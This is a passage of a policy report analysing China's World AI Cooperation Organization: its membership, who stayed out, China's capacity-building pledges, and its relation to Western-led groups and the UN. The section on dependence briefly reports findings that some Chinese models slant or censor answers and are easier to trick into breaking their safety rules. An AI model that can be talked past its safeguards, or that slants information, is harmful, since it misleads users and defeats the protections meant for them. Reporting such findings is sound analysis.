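| OECD AI principles | Capability | −1.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 4 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
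| G7 Hiroshima Process | Values | −1.5 | 0.30 | 0 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | Regional | −2.0 | 0.33 | 0 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would fill a gap because no existing organization combines membership open to all, entry without a values test, and an agenda that puts development first. Only China's 2023 Initiative has the same combination, and that is a statement of principles. They anticipate the objection that they left out the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency with nearly universal membership that has worked on the digital divide for decades. They reply, fairly, that it is a technical agency and doesn't make general rules for AI.

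However, how empty the position looks depends on small scoring judgments. UNESCO's recommendation, which its member states, including China, adopted in 2021, is also open to all and has the top development score. It comes out at +1.0, half a point below China's Initiative, and raising it one step on one principle would make the two equal.

The entry codes also have problems. The paper defines four, but its table gives three of the cases a fifth label, "club". The paper classes the OECD principles as restricted by capability, although governments don't have to pass a technical test to adhere to them, and elsewhere it groups the OECD with bodies that share democratic values.

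The orientation formula is a bigger weakness. It subtracts safety from development, which makes the two opposites by definition. A body that cared a great deal about both would score near the middle, beside one that cared about neither. The formula also adds three terms but subtracts only two, so a document that gave full weight to all five principles would score +1.0 and fall on the development side of the map.

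Readers can therefore infer very little about WAICO's attitude to safety from its total of +2.0. WAICO could have reached that total with full marks for sovereignty, development, openness and safety and none for rights, or with full marks for the first three and half marks for both safety and rights. Anyone comparing WAICO with the Western-led groups on frontier risk needs to know which combination produced the total.

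The signed agreement allows a rough score. Safety deserves at least half a mark, and arguably a full one, because making AI safe and dealing with its risks is one of WAICO's four purposes. Rights probably deserve none, since Hárs found no discussion of human rights in any of the statements about WAICO. With full marks for development and openness, and a half or full mark for sovereignty, the total is between +1.5 and +2.5. That is roughly where Guey and colleagues put WAICO, but the score would be due mainly to its founders favouring development and leaving out human rights. WAICO's stated aims on safety may be close to those of the G7, although its listed functions include no work specifically on safety.

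Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University, a state university in Beijing, and the fifth is at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. They declare no competing interests, but scholars at a Chinese state university have little to gain from belittling a project that the premier announced, and this may have influenced the scores that depend on judgment. Still, the authors rate WAICO the least developed of the fifteen cases in its means of acting, and they published their scores and data so that others could check them. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether independent coders would arrive at the same scores.

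Some of the paper's scores are out of date. In June WAICO had a name, a host city and a statement of purpose, which earned it one point out of five for formalization. The signed text provides for all five scored items: a charter, a secretariat, a way to raise a budget, voting rules and a membership procedure. Judged by that text, WAICO now scores five, the same as the EU AI Act, but this far overstates what exists. If a secretariat counts only when its staff are known, and a budget only when a sum is agreed, WAICO scores three, level with the G7 process and the safety-institute network. A strict scorer might also withhold the membership point until the agreement enters into force.

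WAICO's perfect score for breadth reflects who may join, and counting actual participation instead also changes the ranking. Its 38 signatories are about a fifth of the world's states. The Hiroshima process, supposedly a club, scored 0.30, but with its Friends Group it currently includes about a third of them. Participation in it requires less of states than joining WAICO does.

The development scores are more reliable because they do not depend on the formula. None of the eight Western or like-minded cases got the top mark, and six got zero. Of the other seven, all but ASEAN's guide to AI governance got the top mark. These scores give some support to signatories who say the established groups neglect development, the signatories' main concern.

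### Testing the study's predictions

Guey and colleagues predicted that WAICO's members would mostly be developing countries that are largely absent from Western-led bodies, and that its founding documents would set no values test or political condition. They also expected little overlap with GPAI.

The prediction about developing countries has come true. Of the named signatories, only Russia, Belarus, Serbia and Georgia are clearly not developing countries in the usual sense, and none belongs to the OECD. But the prediction was not a bold one, because its authors had already seen reports of which regions China was inviting. They say they based the prediction on those reports because there was no official list.

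The prediction that there would be no values test has also come true. Magliveras found no membership criteria in the agreement. Members accept the purposes of the UN Charter, which mention human rights, but every UN member has already accepted them. This prediction was also easy to make, because China proposed from the start that the organization be open to all states.

The overlap with GPAI is the most interesting of the three because it depends on governments' choices. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to GPAI and have signed the WAICO agreement. GPAI has also invited Malaysia to take part. Including the OECD's members, GPAI has about 45 member countries. If the 37 named signatories were a random sample of the world's states, about nine would be GPAI members, so an overlap of three is small.

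Under a test set in advance, a small overlap between WAICO's signatories and GPAI's members would show states choosing opposite sides. This fits the OECD's 38 members, none of which signed although all were free to, but it doesn't fit the rest of GPAI. The known GPAI members outside the OECD are Argentina, Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Three of these seven signed up to WAICO, compared with fewer than a quarter of the other states outside the OECD. Seven countries are too few for a firm conclusion, but there is no sign among them that belonging to GPAI discourages developing countries from signing up to WAICO. Most WAICO signatories never joined GPAI, for reasons unrelated to WAICO.

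The other Western-led groups add to the overlap.

| Group | What a state needs to join | Participants | WAICO signatories among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | An invitation from the existing members | 7 states and the EU | None |
| Hiroshima Friends Group | Support for the process | 66 | At least 5: Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Vietnam |
| GPAI | Support for the OECD principles and members' consent | About 45 | 3: Brazil, Senegal, Serbia |
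| Safety-institute network | A suitable public body and members' consent | 10 | 1: Kenya |

The figure for the Friends Group is a minimum. Cambodia joined in May 2024 and Vietnam in December 2024, according to the Japanese ministry's *News & Updates*. Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos and Malaysia sent ministers to the group's meeting in Tokyo in March 2026 and signed China's agreement four months later. They were four of only nine countries that sent ministers, according to the ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026). Brazil attended as an observer.

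At least nine of the 37 named signatories, or about a quarter, belong to a Western-led group. They include Brazil and Indonesia, the most populous signatories apart from China and Pakistan. Serbia hosted GPAI's ministerial meeting in Belgrade in December 2024 and signed in Shanghai less than two years later. Hárs attributes its signature to Chinese investment, which may be right, but Serbia has clearly not switched sides.

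These governments seem to treat the groups as separate services and use each for what it offers. The texts do not prohibit this. Even China and Russia joined other G20 leaders in 2019 in welcoming AI principles drawn from the OECD's. Conflict would probably come later, if WAICO adopted standards that contradicted rules a member had accepted elsewhere. Serbia and Georgia, for example, are candidates for EU membership, although Georgia's accession has stalled. If either joined the EU, it would have to apply the EU AI Act, whatever the WAICO Council recommended.

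### Who has stayed out

No EU member has signed, nor have the United States, Japan, South Korea or Australia. Magliveras expects that the EU will never be interested because it already has binding rules on AI, but China and Kazakhstan have such rules too, so that cannot be the whole reason. Hárs gives a better explanation. He says the EU's approach is so fundamentally different that it is unlikely to be compatible with WAICO, and notes that the Council of Europe, a wider human rights organization, bases its AI treaty on human rights too.

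Hárs attributes the American absence to Washington's opposition to regulating AI. That explanation seems insufficient, because WAICO has no clear power to regulate anything. A commercial motive is at least as plausible. *China’s WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, published by India's World, quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, as saying in New Delhi earlier in 2026 that the United States wants "to make sure the world uses the American AI stack", meaning its chips, models and software. An organization that introduces governments to mostly Chinese suppliers would work against that aim.

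India is the most important developing country to stay out of WAICO. Its delegation to the Shanghai conference was led by a joint secretary, a senior civil servant but not a minister. India's World attributes the decision not to join to concern about Chinese influence in critical technologies and to the state of relations between the two countries. Hárs gives two other reasons: Pakistan, which used Chinese weapons in its last armed clash with India, was among the founders, and India tends to follow European regulation.

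The explanation in India's World is the most convincing. AI differs from other areas in which India works with China because it could make Indian companies and public services depend on Chinese technology. Some of that dependence already exists, since Indian firms cut their costs by using open-weight models from Chinese companies (models that anyone can download, run and modify), and staying out of WAICO will not change this. Pakistan's presence alone is unlikely to have kept India away, because India already sits with Pakistan in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and with both Pakistan and China in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. An interest in European law doesn't explain India's absence either, since Brazil drew on the EU's approach for its own AI bill and still signed.

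Hárs attributes the Philippines' absence to its dispute with China in the South China Sea, where an arbitration tribunal ruled in the Philippines' favour in 2016. The dispute surely matters, but other countries with claims in those waters have signed. Malaysia did so on the first day, and Brunei and Vietnam followed two weeks later.

Hárs calls Thailand's absence "somewhat of a mystery", given how close its ties with China have become. It can't be a boycott, because Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul spoke at the Shanghai conference and welcomed China's participation in a Thai platform for sharing intelligence across borders, Caixin Global reported. Thailand may be slow, or it may want to see the organization work first. Singapore has a less obvious need for WAICO than most of its neighbours, as it already belongs to GPAI and the safety-institute network, but its government has given no known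 public explanation for its absence.

Oman is the only Gulf monarchy to have signed. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which have not signed, are spending heavily on data centres and could have helped to pay for computing power that poorer signatories lack. For now, China is the only signatory that could finance this on a large scale.

India, the Philippines, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, all absent from WAICO, also belong to Pax Silica, an initiative that the United States started in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips and AI and reduce reliance on China. None of the four has said that American pressure or the promise of American chips kept it out of WAICO. Pax Silica also cannot explain the absence of Saudi Arabia and Thailand, which do not belong to it, and its members can still join WAICO. Kazakhstan has signed up to both, and its president, Kassym-Jomart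 Tokayev, offered to host WAICO's regional office for Central Asia, according to Caixin Global.

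## What capacity-building means and what has been promised

Most of the governments that signed in Shanghai seem to want practical help with AI more than another place to discuss it. The official term for that help is capacity-building, which covers several different things, and a country may need all of them at once. Suppose Mozambique's health ministry wanted software that looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. It would need a model, computers to run it on, and X-rays from Mozambican clinics to check that it works on local patients and machines. It would also need technicians to maintain the software and officials able to decide whether it was safe to use. A seminar in Beijing might help the technicians or the officials, but the ministry would still need the model, the computers and the X-rays.

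### The AI divide

The AI divide is the gap between countries in their ability to build, use and profit from AI. Microsoft estimated that about 25% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, against 14% in the Global South. The gap is much wider for some of what countries need to build or adapt AI themselves.

Computing power is highly concentrated. Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialized for AI. Companies elsewhere can rent computing power abroad, but they usually pay in foreign currency and put their data under another country's laws. Models come from even fewer places. By Stanford University's count, American institutions produced 40 notable models in 2024, Chinese institutions 15 and European three. Open-weight models narrow this gap, though the largest need expensive chips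 to run.

Some languages also have too little training data, which more chips would not fix. Common Crawl is a free archive of web pages that many developers use to train language models. More than two-fifths of its pages are in English and only about 0.01% are in Swahili, which has over 100 million speakers. Models therefore tend to be worse at Swahili than at English, and will stay worse until somebody collects more Swahili text and speech.

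Training people in AI is harder where few of them are online. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 94% of people in high-income countries used the internet in 2025, compared with 23% in low-income countries. Regulatory skill is difficult to measure, but a UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries had not taken part in any of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Officials from those countries have had fewer chances to learn how others regulate AI or to influence the rules.

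Chinese scholars describe the divide in similar terms. *Research on the Evolutionary Dynamics of the Global AI Divide* (Fang, Zhao and Zhong, 2026) covers computing, data, skills and rules, along with the unequal profits of large and small companies. It warns of a new "great divergence" between rich and poor countries, like the one that followed the industrial revolution. *分化的南方* ("The Divided South"), a Fudan University report by Cai Cuihong and Guan Hang (2026), argues that unequal access to chips, capital and influence also divides the Global South itself. Brazil can consider building a national supercomputer, whereas Lesotho may first need a few engineers who can evaluate suppliers' products.

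### What China offered in July 2026

Xi announced the main promises at WAIC on 17 July 2026, the day after the signing. The full speech is in BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference & High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026). Xi made each promise in China's name and gave WAICO no role in carrying out any of them. The table lists these promises beside the work the founding agreement assigns to WAICO.

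| Offer | Stated scale | Who is to provide it | WAICO's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and seminar places | 5,000 over five years | Chinese government | None stated |
| AI application cooperation centres | With six regional groupings | Chinese government and the groupings | None stated |
| MAZU weather-warning system | 30 countries | Chinese government | None stated |
| Open-source models and software | None | Mainly Chinese companies, with government encouragement | To encourage joint work |
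| Matching of supply and demand | None | Companies, institutes and governments | To run the platform |

The six groupings are ASEAN, the Arab League, the African Union, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, BRICS (a group of large emerging economies) and the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States. Many of their members have not signed the WAICO agreement, so a country can benefit from these centres without joining.

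China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, and other departments published a separate action plan on the same day. The plan covers data, computing power, open-source software, industrial uses, talent, standards, safety and ethics, and includes support for developing countries, according to Global Times' *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026). This too is a Chinese government programme, and the official summary published by Xinhua gives no budget or amount of computing power.

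### How much the offers amount to

The training offer is the easiest to measure. Five thousand places over five years is 1,000 a year. Xi offered them to developing countries in general, and if about 130 countries shared them equally, each would get seven or eight a year. If only the 37 signatories other than China shared them, each would get about 27. In 2024 China made a much larger offer to African countries, promising 60,000 training places over three years, across all subjects.

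The length of the courses also matters. In Asia Times (2026), Bilal Habib Qazi, a research analyst in Islamabad, described the offer as "training and research opportunities", which could suggest posts lasting years. But the official English version of Xi's speech says "training and seminar programs", and the Chinese term also refers to courses. The first course ran for six days at Peking University, from 7 to 12 September 2026. Legal Daily (2026) reported that Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, called it an immediate step towards carrying out the pledge. If all the courses lasted six days, a year's 1,000 places would provide 6,000 days of training, about as much as 27 people studying for a full working year. Some courses may be longer, but the announcement did not say so.

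This will not produce many engineers, but it is still useful for officials. A regulator who spends a week with colleagues from other countries can learn which questions to ask a supplier and whom to call later.

MAZU may do more good for its cost. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather and can then produce a forecast in minutes on a single machine with a suitable chip, whereas traditional methods need a supercomputer. A country that cannot afford one might therefore get much better warnings of storms and floods, although someone still has to get those warnings to people in time. Xi did not name the 30 countries.

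The promise on open-source models is vaguer. The chair's statement from the conference, also printed by BRICS Africa Channel, supports open-source development but calls for respecting "the independent choices of enterprises", which means companies will decide what to release. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, points out in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that companies earn little from models anyone can use for free. If losses forced them to stop releasing models, countries could keep the ones they had already downloaded, but those would soon be out of date.

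China has said least about providing computing power. On 23 October 2026 Wang Yi announced a progress report on China's two-year-old plan for AI capacity-building. A Foreign Ministry spokesman later said its conclusions called for supplying "models, data, talent" and other elements, according to China News Service (2026). Those other elements may include computing power, which the July action plan does mention. But American export controls have left China short of advanced chips, so it has few to spare.

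Chinese officials have set a demanding goal for capacity-building. At the opening of the September workshop, Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin said the key was helping countries gain the underlying ability to develop AI independently, Yicai reported. Guo Jiakun used almost the same words on 26 October, calling these "foundational capabilities" a right of every country, according to Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026). The July offers are modest by that standard, because most of them would help countries use AI that somebody else has built.

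### How the matching platform might work

WAICO's own contribution could be the platform for matching supply and demand. Its founders have not explained how the platform will run, but the UN has a similar service for climate technology, the Climate Technology Centre and Network. A developing country's government names one office to submit requests. The centre's staff help turn a broad request into a project with a defined result, then choose a supplier from a network of companies and institutes. The centre pays for the work, up to about $250,000 per request.

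For the X-ray software, Mozambique's contact office would describe the clinics, the equipment they have and the accuracy they need. WAICO's staff would look for suppliers, and several suppliers could test their models on the same set of Mozambican X-rays. The ministry would then choose one, perhaps with advice from experts independent of the bidders.

The climate centre can give neutral advice partly because donors pay. If WAICO only introduces buyers to sellers, poor countries will still need a loan or a grant, and the most likely lender is a Chinese state bank that prefers Chinese suppliers. WAICO could reduce this problem by letting companies from non-member states bid and publishing prices. Magliveras's account of the agreement mentions no rule on either point.

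### What the signatories want

Kazakhstan is the most enthusiastic signatory after China. President Tokayev told the conference that WAICO could become "a leading international institution", according to Xinhua. Kazakhstan has offered to host a regional office, and seems to want recognition as Central Asia's AI centre as well as technology. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, praised China's help for developing countries and asked for an AI future that respects national sovereignty. Thailand has not signed, but its prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, made the clearest demand of any leader there. He wanted emerging economies to contribute to AI and not merely consume technology "developed elsewhere", according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). All three leaders spoke as guests of the Chinese government, at an event where criticism would have been awkward.

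No comparable explanation has turned up from Brazil, Kenya or Indonesia. Who signed for each country is a weak clue to its motives. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs and Kazakhstan its minister for AI. South Africa's science minister and Togo's minister of digital transformation also signed. These governments probably hope for investment and projects. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that ambassadors signed for Iran and Sudan. This may mean that diplomacy mattered more to those two governments, or only that no minister was free to travel.

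National plans are a better guide to what governments want. Brazil's 2024 AI plan called for spending about 23 billion reais (roughly four billion dollars) over several years, including on a powerful supercomputer and on models that work well in Portuguese. Kenya's 2025 strategy prioritizes infrastructure, data and research. Both governments want the kind of independent ability that Liu described, and short courses would meet only a small part of that goal.

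### The case for putting development first

Qazi argues that WAICO "addresses a real gap" because many developing countries have had few ways to influence AI rules and have mostly had to accept other countries' rules. The figures on computing, data and participation support the claim about limited influence. Guey and colleagues also found in their comparison that the Western-led groups put little emphasis on development. The safety institutes' testing and the G7's code of conduct do not provide a clinic in Mozambique with a model it can run.

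Western governments have also worked on the problem. Italy used its G7 presidency in 2024 to plan an AI hub for Africa with the UN Development Programme, and the hub opened in Rome the next year. Canada and Britain have paid for AI research in African universities. These are side projects for these governments, whereas development is meant to be WAICO's main focus. That is a good reason for WAICO to exist, provided it delivers something the Chinese government would not have delivered anyway.

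### Old programmes under a new name

Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), doubts that it will. She writes that WAICO mostly looks like a "container for AI-related activities already happening bilaterally", and that its vagueness is typical of recent Chinese initiatives.

The record so far supports her. The workshop that Mao presented as the first result of the July pledge was the fourth in a series. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described an earlier workshop, in October 2025, as carrying out a 2024 UN resolution and China's own capacity-building plan. The World Internet Conference (2026), a Chinese-led organization, was already listing such workshops among China's contributions in June 2026. China has therefore counted one series of workshops towards several promises. The BRICS centre is not entirely new either. In *China's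 Pivot on Global AI*, Arindrajit Basu (2026), a doctoral researcher at Leiden University, notes that China set up an AI centre for BRICS in Shanghai in January 2025 and has another for Laos.

Bringing scattered programmes together can improve them. At present, China decides who gets a place on each course and what the course covers. If WAICO took over the courses, its Council could set the curriculum, choose teachers from several countries and publish how many places each member received. Basu expected China to use WAICO to expand and consolidate its network of centres. So far, however, China still runs the programmes, and recipients have no more say in them than before.

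If China published how many people it had trained in AI before July 2026, readers could tell whether the 5,000 places were additional. Neither Wang's announcement of the progress report nor the Foreign Ministry's summary of it gives a total.

### Dependence on Chinese suppliers

Basu's objection is about control. Chinese companies such as Huawei already supply important parts of the digital networks of many countries in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America, which gives China leverage over how those countries use the technology. Basu also mentions allegations that China has spied through hidden access points in such equipment, and warns that a Chinese language model might automatically censor content about the right to protest, wherever people use it.

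In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from DeepSeek and found that they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models. The center has an interest in the result, but other researchers have also found that Chinese models avoid or slant answers on sensitive topics. Such censorship would matter a great deal in software for schools or newsrooms but very little in software that reads X-rays.

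How much control a supplier has depends on what it supplies. If a hospital sends its X-rays to a company's cloud, that company can see the data, raise the price or end the service. If the hospital runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer can do none of these things. The hospital's engineers can also retrain the model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of a DeepSeek model that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Few ministries have people who could do the same, so technical training is the best protection against dependence, and the July offers provide too little of it.

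Open weights also create safety risks. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into breaking their safety rules than comparable Western ones. Countries that adopt these models take on that weakness, along with the wider dangers of powerful models that can't be recalled once released. She suggests that WAICO could help by encouraging stricter testing.

Basu accepts that Chinese offers are often cheaper and faster to install than Western ones, and that the training brings recipients "important developmental opportunities". Many governments also buy from both Chinese and Western suppliers. Kazakhstan, WAICO's keenest supporter, opened a national supercomputer in 2025 that uses chips from the American company Nvidia. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, makes open models for Southeast Asian languages. It has built versions on models from both Google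 and China's Alibaba, and people in Indonesia and Malaysia can use either.

Changing a model, though, is much easier than changing a data centre or a telephone network. A country that gets its chips, cloud services and maintenance from one supplier will have trouble switching, whether that supplier is Chinese or American. The dependence argument is therefore strongest against large infrastructure deals and weakest against free models and courses. Blablová notes that American policy on foreign access to AI has changed quickly and confusingly, including short-lived export licences for access to Anthropic's models. She thinks China may look like the more predictable partner. For most governments, adding a second supplier would protect them better than refusing the Chinese one.

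### Standards that spread through use

Blablová expects that norms, like technical standards, may spread with "infrastructure and model integration rather than through documents". For example, an education ministry that installs a Chinese model may keep its content filters because nobody has time to write new ones. A regulator may copy the safety checklist from a course in Beijing because it has no other. Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19, also writing for CEIAS, argues that institutions gradually change what people accept as good practice by training officials and building networks. He expects the result to favour state control of information.

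This is plausible, but the evidence so far is mixed. Basu observes that many governments now block websites or shut down the internet, including democracies such as India and Indonesia, and attributes this mainly to domestic politics rather than imitation of China. After a decade of Chinese and Russian diplomacy on the internet, he thinks developing countries are unlikely to adopt Chinese and Russian views wholesale. Recent AI laws offer similar evidence. Kazakhstan and Vietnam both passed general AI laws in late 2025 that sort systems by risk, much as the EU's does, while China has no single law of this kind.

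Standards can also spread from American companies to Chinese ones. DeepSeek designed its online service to accept requests in OpenAI's format, so that developers could switch with few changes to their software. OpenAI's format thus became a common standard without any government agreeing to it. Standards are more worrying when they make switching harder, as with data formats that only one company's systems can read. WAICO's members could insist on open formats in anything the matching platform arranges.

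### What the United States and the UN offer

The American alternative is mainly commercial. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to export complete packages of American chips, models and software, with help from government lenders. The programme suits countries that can pay, and American chips are better than anything China can sell. It offers less to governments that first need trained staff. Basu notes that the United States has also withdrawn from the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build cybersecurity skills.

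The Washington Examiner's opinion article *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) points to a newer answer, a statement on emerging technologies that G20 innovation ministers agreed on 2 September 2026. The statement covers workforce training, standards, intellectual property and investment in AI supply chains. It is hard to see it as a rival to the Chinese pledges, although the headline calls it "a better offer" from Trump, because China also agreed to it and the article's account of it mentions no training places or money for poorer countries.

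The UN has the most ambitious plan, but its funding is the least certain. In February 2026 Guterres called for a global fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries, with a target of three billion dollars. WAICO's members would together pay less than five million dollars a year at the postal rates used in the earlier example. A three-billion-dollar fund could buy far more computing power than anything in the July offers, and no single supplier would control it. But when Guterres announced the target, governments and companies had yet to provide the money.

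## Rival to Western-led groups, supplement to the UN, or caucus

WAICO's signatories kept their places in other AI bodies when they signed, so membership lists are little help in working out what the organization is for. WAICO could be a rival that draws states or rule-making away from existing bodies, a supplement that does work those bodies leave undone, or a caucus where members agree on positions to take to other meetings, above all at the UN. It could play more than one of these roles, but each would leave different evidence.

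| Role | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | Members neglect other bodies, or adopt WAICO rules that conflict with theirs | Members stay active elsewhere, and WAICO's rules fit existing ones |
| Supplement | WAICO delivers help that no existing body provides | WAICO relabels old programmes or repeats the UN's work |
| Caucus | Members back the same text at the UN after a Council meeting | Members still disagree at the UN on subjects the Council has discussed |

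### The argument that WAICO is a rival

The political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane call this kind of rivalry "competitive regime creation" in *Contested Multilateralism* (2014). It happens when states dissatisfied with an existing institution found a new one to challenge its rules. In a well-known case, Germany, Denmark and Spain led the founding of the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009, partly because they thought the older International Energy Agency neglected renewable power. The two agencies signed a partnership agreement three years later, so a challenger can also become a partner.

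Guey and colleagues argue that this idea is the best way to understand WAICO. For them to be right, four things have to be true:

1. WAICO's founders are dissatisfied with the existing bodies.
2. They cannot change those bodies from within.
3. WAICO will do overlapping work under different norms.
4. States will shift their effort to it.

China's dissatisfaction is easy to show, but the other founders' is less clear. Basu traces China's dissatisfaction to the 1990s, when American diplomats promoted a lightly regulated internet and China had to accept international arrangements it distrusted. *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) summarizes a joint statement in which three Brazilian ministries explained why Brazil signed. They said WAICO was meant to narrow gaps in access to AI and let members coordinate strategy, share good practice and do scientific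 work together. None of these aims is a complaint about the G7 or the OECD, and Brazil may simply want another source of help.

China can't change the G7 from within, because it has no seat there and no way to apply for one. It has had more of a hearing in other Western-led settings. It signed the declaration of the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted in 2023, and the statement of the 2025 Paris summit, which the United States and Britain both refused to sign. At the UN, China can propose texts and get them adopted. So although it can't change the Western clubs from within, it could have taken its whole plan to the UN. But the UN could not offer a headquarters in Shanghai or a governing council on which the United States has no vote.

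WAICO's planned work on governance rules and standards overlaps with the OECD's. It hardly overlaps with the safety institutes' work, because none of its listed functions mentions testing models. The G7's Hiroshima Process is a weaker competitor than it was in 2023. G7 leaders adopted nine declarations at their June 2026 summit in Évian, France, none of which mentioned the process, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). WAICO's norms differ from those of the Western-led groups, mainly on human rights. Its largest overlap is with the UN, whose agencies have trained officials and debated digital standards for decades. If WAICO takes work from any other body, it will probably be from those agencies.

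The fourth premise, that states will shift their effort, has the least evidence. No signatory is known to have left a Western-led group, and at least nine belong to one. According to Magliveras, more than 100 countries sent representatives to the Shanghai conference, so most of those present did not sign. China has not moved its own effort out of the UN either. In the week after the signing, it took its paper on digital sovereignty to a new UN body on information technology security. On 31 July, its UN mission briefed other governments in New York on the conference's results, according to People's Daily's *中国が国連で世界AI大会・AIグローバルガバナンスハイレベル会合のブリーフィングを開催* (2026).

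Governments could still shift away from Western-led groups gradually. A ministry with only two officials who understand AI can't send them to every meeting, and it might start skipping the OECD's without announcing it. For now, the view that the organization is a rival fits China's motives fairly well but fits other governments' behaviour poorly.

### Comparison with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

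Many people also expected the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), an earlier Chinese-led institution, to become a rival. Xi proposed it in 2013, while the US Congress was holding up a reform that would give China more votes in the International Monetary Fund. The United States urged its allies to stay out. Britain announced in March 2015 that it would join anyway, and Germany, France and Italy followed within days. The bank opened in Beijing in January 2016 with 57 founding members and has since grown to about 110, though the United States and Japan have never joined.

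The AIIB then did much of its early business with the World Bank, which it had been expected to threaten. The two banks signed a co-financing agreement in April 2016, and many of the AIIB's first loans supported projects that the World Bank or the Asian Development Bank had prepared. European members kept lending through the older banks. Although the AIIB's founders were dissatisfied and its work overlapped with that of the older banks, states did not shift their effort away from those banks. This is the best precedent for expecting WAICO to operate alongside existing groups.

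But WAICO lacks much of what made this possible. The AIIB had 100 billion dollars of authorized capital, and European governments wanted a say in how it was spent and a chance of contracts for their companies. WAICO's members will probably pay a few million dollars a year between them, which gives a rich country little reason to join. The Europeans also joined the AIIB while states were still negotiating its charter, and they pressed for strict lending standards. A Western government that joined WAICO now would have to accept a finished agreement, although it could still influence the rules of procedure if it joined early enough.

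Investors also impose some discipline on the AIIB, which borrows on international bond markets and so needs a high credit rating and a reputation for careful lending. WAICO would face no similar pressure from investors if it recommended a weak safety standard.

The comparison also suggests that Western states are staying out of WAICO for reasons other than voting power. China holds about 26% of the votes in the AIIB, enough to block the biggest decisions, which need a three-quarters majority. In WAICO it appears to have one vote, like every other member, yet none of the Western states that joined the bank has signed. India is the AIIB's second-largest shareholder and has borrowed heavily from it, but it has also stayed out of WAICO. Governments apparently regard AI as more sensitive than roads and power stations, and they trust China less than they did in 2015.

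### WAICO and the UN

Chinese officials say that WAICO will support the UN. Basu notes that in its 2025 action plan, China called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI and endorsed the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in 2024. WAICO's agreement also lists convergence with the UN's work as one of the organization's functions.

China's record at the UN gives the claim some support. On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity-building by consensus. Basu describes the resolution as connecting AI, sustainable development and national sovereignty. The United States supported it, and China had co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI three months earlier. China and Zambia then set up a Group of Friends, the UN's term for an informal group of states that promote an issue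 together. It includes about eighty countries and UN entities and holds seminars on AI capacity-building. Basu credits the group with proposing the resolution, but it first met in December 2024, five months after the vote.

Guterres encouraged the idea that WAICO and the UN have the same goals. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he told the conference in Shanghai, according to Xinhua, after warning against letting "a handful of countries" govern AI. China would be one of that handful. The first report of the UN's scientific panel on AI put China's share of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 15% and the American share at 75%, leaving about 10% for all other countries. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and his successor need not share his goodwill toward WAICO.

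The UN already has the panel and the Global Dialogue, but they might leave a gap. The panel has 40 members from all five UN regions and is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. It reviews the evidence, but the chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicize its findings. The Dialogue brought together all 193 member states, along with companies, researchers and civil society groups, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its sessions covered AI's opportunities, the AI divide, safety, and human rights and oversight.

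More than 1,500 written submissions preceded the meeting. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Most governments therefore asked for the kind of help WAICO promises.

Neither UN body can provide it. The panel has no projects, and the Dialogue lasts two days and has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Chinese commentators base their case for WAICO as a supplement on gaps like these. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), a podcast from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, presented WAICO as a way to strengthen the Global South's voice and discussed which gaps in existing frameworks it could fill. A commentary by the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) recommended starting with "non-controversial public goods" such as climate modelling, disaster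 response and farming. On 26 October 2026, Guo Jiakun said that global governance would not become fairer unless the Global South's capacity grew, according to Xinhua's Russian service.

The strongest reply is that the UN is more than a panel and an annual meeting. The UN Development Programme and UNESCO have offices across the developing world, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) already works on digital skills and standards. In July 2026 the ITU started a commission on AI with about 44 members, including heads of state or government from Kazakhstan and Togo and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Google. The commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people who are offline. China could have given its money and training places to these bodies, or to the global fund that Guterres proposed, instead of creating another organization.

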